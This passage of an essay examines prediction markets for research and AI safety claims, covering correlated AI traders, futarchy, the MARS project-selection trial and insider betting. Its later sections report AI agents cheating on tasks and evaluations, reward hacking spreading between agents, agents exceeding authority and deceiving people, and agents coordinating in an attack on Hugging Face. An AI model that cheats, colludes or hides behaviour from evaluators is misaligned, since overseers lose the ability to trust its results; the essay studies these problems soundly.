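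In a subsidised market on research papers, people might leave even sooner. Suppose AI traders move a price from 50% to 75% within minutes. A person who reads the paper for three hours and puts the probability at 80% expects to make 70 cents, when she would have expected $19 at the original price. If she finds a flaw that all the programs missed and lowers her estimate to 22%, she expects to make about $62, so she can still profit from correcting a shared mistake. But if only one paper in ten has such a flaw, she must read for 30 hours on average to find one, and she earns less than $70 in total. At $50 an hour, those 30 hours are worth $1,500.

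Human traders who stay may copy the AI price or ask the same model for advice. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts did move towards what language models would have said, but no more than you'd expect from people learning the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated. The crowd was also far more accurate than those models, so it had little reason to copy them, much less than forecasters have to copy today's best systems.

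### The case for AI traders

Without AI traders, a market would often have hardly any trading, as in SCORE's first round. AI traders that have read the paper, its code and its logs are therefore worth having, even if together they provide only the equivalent of two independent opinions.

AI traders are also cheap. In Astral Codex Ten's test, one company's AI forecaster researched and answered whether rates of the common cold would halve by 2040 in five minutes for $8. At that price, forecasts on all thousand Zurich papers would cost $8,000, while paying people $50 an hour to read each paper for three hours would cost $150,000. The AI's forecast for the chance of cold rates halving was 7%, a rival system's was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. The three may have agreed because they were all right, or because they relied on the same evidence.

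AI traders can keep obvious errors out of many markets at once. Galanis cites studies of stock markets in which fast automated trading made prices more accurate and trading easier, though another study found that such trading discouraged people from gathering new information. Pooling judgments can also help, even when the judges share errors. *SynthAVE*'s panel of 21 judges beat each of its members, although the 21 were equivalent to fewer than three independent judges.

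It is less clear whether AI traders can combine genuinely different information. In Galanis's two easier set-ups, the median market priced the correct answer at almost $1. The price fell to 73 cents in a harder set-up and 50 cents in the hardest, where traders had to reason through several layers of what the others knew. Newer models did better in every set-up except the hardest. People have similar difficulty with such puzzles, but *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary auctions among language models settled on the competitive price less reliably than auctions among people.

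### Which remedies would help?

Verifying traders' identities makes it much harder for one person to run a thousand accounts, but a thousand verified people could still use the same model. Begin and colleagues suggest that platforms also track the effective number of traders and consider requiring traders to disclose which model they use. Traders could lie about this, but platforms could detect it when accounts keep making the same mistakes as each other.

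Deposits do little to deter fake accounts if the operator always returns them. A $50 deposit on each of 1,000 accounts ties up $50,000, but at 5% interest that costs the trader only about $200 a month. The operator must also catch fake accounts and keep their deposits. Even then, deposits don't reduce the errors that traders share.

**Limits per model family** stop the most popular model from dominating the price. *Hidden Clones* (2026) explains that a large family of near-identical models has little more information than one member, but every member gets a vote. The benefit of limits is modest because errors are also correlated between families. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. At those levels, the effective number of independent models could not exceed 1.9 with one family or 2.9 with any number of families. When Kohli kept only the best judge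 from each of the seven companies, the effective number fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The limits would also restrict the best model along with the weaker ones in its family.

A separate human-only market can reveal mistakes that all the models share. Chandrashekar and colleagues' market cost about $200 per paper, so running a human-only market on 50 randomly chosen papers would cost about $10,000. A large gap between a paper's prices in the human-only and main markets would suggest the paper is worth auditing, but wouldn't show which price was right. Keeping AI out is also difficult, because a verified person can still ask a chatbot what to bet.

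Combining the human and AI prices may or may not help. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster with different errors can add more than a stronger one who repeats what the group already knows. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), however, combining the best human with the best model gave worse predictions than using the model alone. Both results make sense, because the benefit of averaging depends on how large the forecasters' errors are and how closely they are correlated. If two forecasters are right on average and their errors are uncorrelated, an equal average beats the better forecaster as long as the weaker one's typical error is less than 1.73 times the better one's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that limit falls to 1.30, and at 0.8 it falls to 1.11.

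The operator could test the traders directly by mixing in **claims with known answers**, taken from unpublished replications or papers with planted errors, and counting how often every model family misses the same problem. This would take many such claims, because even if at least one family catches the problem in each of 50 false claims, the true rate of shared misses could still be as high as 6%. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, and agents that recognise a test might take more care over it.

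Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to detect mistakes that models share without knowing the right answers. The operator asks each model separately about a claim and its exact opposite, such as "A scored higher than B" and "A scored lower than B", where ties are impossible. If two models accept both statements, they have both accepted a false one. In tests on models' written answers, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the test. It can't catch two models that accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

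## Claims that an AI system is safe

Rerunning the test is enough to settle a bet on a training method. But a claim that an AI system is safe is mostly a claim about what won't happen once people use it, and a clean record is weak evidence for that. If each new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the first 100 models have a 90% chance of causing none. If the risk is 1 in 100, they still have a 37% chance of causing none.

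### Small risks and worthless winnings

Traders earn very little by correcting small probabilities. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a model causes a serious accident within a year, and an LMSR market with b = 100 opens at 0.1%. A trader who studies the model and puts the risk at 1% expects to make $1.41 by moving the price there. One who puts it at 0.01% expects to make 7 cents. The operator could lose up to $691, ten times as much as in a market that opens at 50%.

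Betting markets can't reward people for predicting the worst accidents. Someone who expects an AI system to kill everyone can't collect if she is right, so a contract that pays out on that event is worth nothing to her. Lesser disasters cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose a trader puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, but thinks there is only a 10% chance that the exchange would still pay out afterwards. A Yes contract is then worth 1 cent to her and a No contract 90 cents, so she should buy No until the price of Yes falls to about 1.1%. Reading that price as a probability would understate her estimate of the risk about ninefold.

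One way around this is to pay the pessimist first. An optimist gives her $100 today, and she repays a larger sum in ten years if the catastrophe hasn't happened. If she puts the risk at 10%, she breaks even by repaying $111, ignoring interest. The extra $11 is only about 1.1% a year, which ordinary differences in borrowing costs could easily hide. The optimist also has to trust her to have the money in ten years. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, a forum post that favours markets on AI companies, lists extinction, confiscated winnings and strange interest rates among the open problems.

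A forecast can also prevent the event it is about. Suppose a trader finds a dangerous flaw in a model and bets on an accident, raising the market's estimate of its probability from 2.5% to 30%. If the developer shelves the model in response, there is no accident, and she loses $33 even though her warning was correct. The usual solution is a contract conditional on release, which returns all stakes if the developer never releases the model. The trader then gets her money back but earns nothing for the warning.

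### What a price conditional on release leaves out

Suppose there are 100 new models. Eighty are sound, and each has a 1% chance of causing serious harm if released. The other 20 are flawed, and each has a 30% chance. Reviewers test all 100, then release 95% of the sound models and 20% of the flawed ones.

| | Sound | Flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Models the reviewers release | 76 | 4 | 80 |
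| Expected cases of harm from those | 0.76 | 1.2 | 1.96 |
| Expected cases if all 100 went out | 0.8 | 6 | 6.8 |

Traders who can't tell the models apart should price each contract at 1.96/80, or about 2.5%. But if every model were released, harm would result in 6.8% of cases overall and in 24% of cases for the 20 models that the reviewers hold back.

The traders' price of 2.5% is right for a customer who wants to know how risky a released model is, but wrong for a developer deciding whether to skip the review, or for a minister who sees low prices and concludes that the review is unnecessary. Better reviewers make the price more misleading about whether the review is needed. If they caught every flawed model, it would fall to 1%.

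A trader who does some research of her own still faces this problem. Suppose she finds worrying signs in one model and thinks there is an even chance that it is flawed. Releasing it regardless of what the reviewers find would carry a 15.5% risk of harm. But if the reviewers release it, that is evidence that they found nothing seriously wrong, so she should price the contract at only 6%. The gap between the price and the risk closes completely only if traders know everything the reviewers know.

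### The argument over futarchy

"Futarchy" is Hanson's name for government by conditional markets, in which people bet on what would follow from each option and the option with the best price is chosen. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objects that these prices measure correlation, while decision-makers need to know what each option would cause. For example, people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be thinner and richer, and trials suggest that the vitamin does little. Dynomight credits a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, with the first general statement of the problem.

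Prices can still mislead when the market makes the decision itself, with no reviewer who has private information. Dynomight illustrates this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, and the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price at the close and refunds bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for coin B. If somebody discovers that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and its buyers will get their money back, and if it always lands heads, they will win.

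Bolton Bailey, a trader, ran this as a real market, in which everyone learned the truth about coin B a day before the close. Until then, people bid the price of B far above that of A. The closing prices were right, so Dynomight proposed a harder version. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals the coin. Before the coin is revealed, a contract on coin B is worth about 74 cents, and the market may close at that price even though the coin has only a 59% chance of landing heads.

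Hanson accepts both results in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), but attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price and before somebody makes the decision. He would avoid this by letting people who have the decision-makers' information trade, and by announcing each decision just before making it. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would run a market before every possible moment, with "wait" as a third option. In an earlier post, *Decision Selection Bias*, he gives an example in which the bias leads a company to keep a chief executive it should dismiss. He built the example as a worst case, and argues that the problem is rare across other patterns of uncertainty.

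Dynomight also proved that no payout formula can restore honest bidding if a low final price cancels the bets. Chen and colleagues had proved a similar result about decision markets. When Dynomight pressed Hanson on whether prices would converge on the true effect of a decision, Hanson replied only that they would converge on the most profitable estimate, and that this is the one to use.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both predict a bias whenever information arrives after trading sets a price but before the decision is made, though they differ on how easily an organisation can prevent this. Preventing it looks hard for AI models, because a safety review is meant to produce new information just before release, and some of its findings, such as ways of getting a model to help with a weapon, are too dangerous to publish. A last round of trading after the review would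 help only if the reviewers could share what they had found or bet on it themselves.

AI forecasters might get around this problem. Alexander explains that a causal forecast can be built from many conditional ones, each holding more of the circumstances fixed. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to forecast but manageable for a program. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing programs on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. For a release, the method could give a separate forecast for each possible set of review findings, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

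### Why not release some models at random?

Statisticians separate cause from correlation by randomising, and a market's operator can do the same by letting a lottery decide a few cases and settling bets only on those, much as it does with random audits. In the example above, if the lottery released five of the 100 models regardless of what the reviewers thought, the correct price for those contracts would be 6.8%, the figure the developer wanted.

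On average, the lottery would release one flawed model and cause 0.34 cases of serious harm, instead of the 0.10 that those five models would have caused under review. That might be tolerable if the harm is a wrong tax calculation, but if it is an epidemic started with a model's help, no regulator could defend improving a market price by releasing a model that had failed its safety review.

Hanson proposes a cheaper version that randomly rejects about 5% of the changes that would otherwise have gone ahead. Holding back a sound model costs money but endangers nobody. However, random rejection improves only the estimate of what happens without a release. Hanson acknowledges that the estimate for changes that do go ahead may stay biased, and that is the estimate needed to judge a dangerous model. A developer could safely randomise smaller choices, such as which approved models go first to a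 limited group of users, but this would reveal nothing about the models that failed the review.

### The MARS trial

Choosing research projects is a much safer place to try futarchy. In autumn 2025, the AI safety startup Geodesic used it to pick projects for MARS, a mentoring programme in Cambridge for people who want to do alignment research. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) describes nine proposals in three groups, one for each mentor or pair of mentors. The best-priced proposal in each group would go ahead. Anyone could trade on Manifold, and each proposal had five contracts:

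- The project produces a post on the forum LessWrong within six months, and it gains at least 50 upvotes in a month.
- If there is a post, it gains at least 150 upvotes in a month.
- The project produces a preprint within nine months.
- If there is a preprint, one of three leading machine-learning conferences accepts it within six months.
- If there is a preprint, other papers cite it at least ten times within a year.

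Geodesic ranked the proposals by the average of the five prices. One winner, "Goal Crystallisation", is about whether a model that fakes good behaviour during training keeps its original goals. Another is about whether language models can monitor their own internal probabilities. The third tests whether models learn which tasks people can supervise well and resist applying their training to other tasks.

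Geodesic voided the bets on the six losing proposals and locked the markets on the three winners until their outcomes were known. The projects began on 1 December 2025, so the contracts on posts and preprints had deadlines between June and September 2026. Those on conferences can stay open until March 2027, and those on citations until September 2027. Geodesic's announcement doesn't give the trading volume, and if trading was light, a single enthusiast could have picked the winners.

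Bailey pointed out that the averaging rule could favor the proposal less likely to end with an accepted paper. Suppose proposal A has an 80% chance of producing a preprint, which would then have a 50% chance of acceptance and a 50% chance of ten citations. Proposal B has only a 20% chance of producing a preprint, but that preprint would be certain to achieve both. A is twice as likely as B to end with an accepted paper (40% against 20%), yet B wins because its three prices average about 73%, against 60% for A. Geodesic confirmed this but kept the rule because it was simple and such cases seemed unlikely.

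A reader asked whether Geodesic would choose some projects at random. Geodesic replied, in the LessWrong version of its announcement, that it saw no need, since the market made the decision and the mentors were trading, as Hanson recommends. Randomising would have done little harm here, because the worst outcome was a weaker project. Letting mentors trade also has a drawback, since a mentor who bets against a preprint can delay it.

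Even after every contract settles, the trial can't show that the market chose well, because nobody will know how the six rejected proposals would have done. The cryptocurrency project Optimism had planned for this problem in a play-money contest earlier that year. According to its *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, the market and an ordinary grants council each picked five projects for grants of the same size, so Optimism could compare the two sets.

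None of the five MARS contracts measures whether a project makes AI safer. The forecasting company FutureSearch used a stricter test in August 2026, when its AI forecasters estimated what AI safety projects would achieve with full funding. One project would succeed only if an AI developer, government institute or standards body took a costly, documented action explicitly based on the project's later work. This test is closer to what a donor wants to know, but it would count a useful project as a failure if a developer adopted its idea without crediting it.

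### A cheating score as a stand-in for safety

A contract on a released model must depend on something outsiders can observe, and published test results are the most convenient choice. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. One benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using.

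A contract might pay if a developer's next model cheats in less than 5% of runs. It would settle within weeks, using a score from Gray Swan rather than the developer. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. But the scores are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so luck could decide a contract with a 5% threshold. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to developers, who have the most to gain from a good score.

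Such a score is an uncertain measure of safety because the benchmark tests agents that work alone, and a model with an excellent score could still behave badly in a large team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and found that those that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of teammates cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

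The measured rate of cheating also depends on who audits the transcripts and how. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), auditors read 1,518 transcripts of 22 models attempting cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful runs under ordinary instructions. Earlier audits had reported 0.3% and 3.4%. The strictest warning cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. A contract has to specify the prompt wording and audit method, or the developer and its critics will each cite a different number.

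Cheating can also spoil other safety tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that looks up the answer to a hacking task seems more dangerous than it is, so a contract on whether it has that hacking ability could pay out wrongly.

No single score covers every danger. Faisal reports that Google's newest models did worse on cheating than OpenAI's and Anthropic's best, but were among the strongest at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. A contract would be more accurate if it named the hazard and left out the word "safe".

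### Incident reports and later corrections

Checking whether a low cheating score means fewer accidents would require comparing the scores with a reliable record of what went wrong later. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts, 121 of them severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them. If money depended on the count, traders could raise it by posting more complaints. Even without manipulation, a popular model would collect more complaints than an obscure one.

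*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is a more careful source. It describes 25 incidents in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. But 18 of the entries come from METR's own evaluations, and they don't include every attempt to cheat that METR found, so a contract on the total would partly be a bet on how METR chooses its entries.

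Any contract on incidents also depends on companies disclosing them. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. The company seems to have known many months before the public did, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026). A contract that pays if a company discloses no incident before a deadline also pays if the company kept an incident secret, which gives a company that holds such contracts another reason not to disclose.

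Facts can also emerge in stages. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were involved. It emerged only later that the agents had been communicating and working together beforehand, as *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August. A contract on whether the agents had coordinated, with an end-of-July deadline, would probably have paid the wrong side.

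A contract could pay out if the developer or a named outside body corrects a particular statement in a model's safety report within two years. The question is narrow enough to settle from public documents. But the contract works only if somebody keeps checking old reports, and few people have a reason to because developers replace models so quickly.

### Should a developer's staff bet?

An engineer who knows that a safety report omits a failed test could correct the market price better than any outsider. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* argues that markets could show the public and policymakers what is going on inside AI companies. It also mentions risks, including leaks of dangerous information and managers changing their behaviour because they expect leaks. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* points out that exchanges have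 courted insiders for the "signal" in their bets, while the insiders' employers are less keen.

Employers and exchanges have already punished people for betting with inside information. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a *WIRED* report that OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on exchanges such as Polymarket. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*, a data company flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets around events at OpenAI since March 2023, though such patterns don't prove that insiders placed the bets. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi fined a video editor $20,000 and suspended him for two years after he traded about $4,000 on his employer's videos.

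Outside evaluators face the same temptation, since they see the results first. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a similar case in accounting. Staff can also lose their jobs for breaching confidentiality without placing a bet. OpenAI dismissed three researchers after an internal investigation found that they had mishandled sensitive information. Some of it may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

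A small subsidised market pays insiders almost nothing for taking those risks. In the example of the 100 models, an engineer who knows that one is flawed could move its price from 2.5% to 30%. She expects to make $52 if the reviewers release it, but they release only a fifth of flawed models, so her overall expected profit is about $10, too little to justify risking her career. The insiders who do bet will mostly be those who can stake large sums on a big exchange, and they have the strongest reason to keep quiet until they have bought all they want.

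An engineer who has bet heavily that an AI system will cause harm could profit by leaving a flaw in place or delaying its repair. Allowing staff to bet only on safety would remove that motive, but then they could warn people only by not betting, which outsiders would hardly notice. Disclosing every staff trade would make the warnings visible, but it would also show managers who had given them.

A confidential survey avoids most of the problems with betting on safety claims. Before each release, an outside reviewer could ask the engineers for their probabilities and their reasons, and pay everyone the same fee. Nobody would profit from a failure, and the reviewer could follow up a worrying answer before the release instead of waiting for a contract to settle. The engineers would have to trust the reviewer to keep their names from their employer, and a flat fee would give them no financial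 reason to think hard. But in the replication projects, unpaid surveys predicted outcomes almost as well as markets did.
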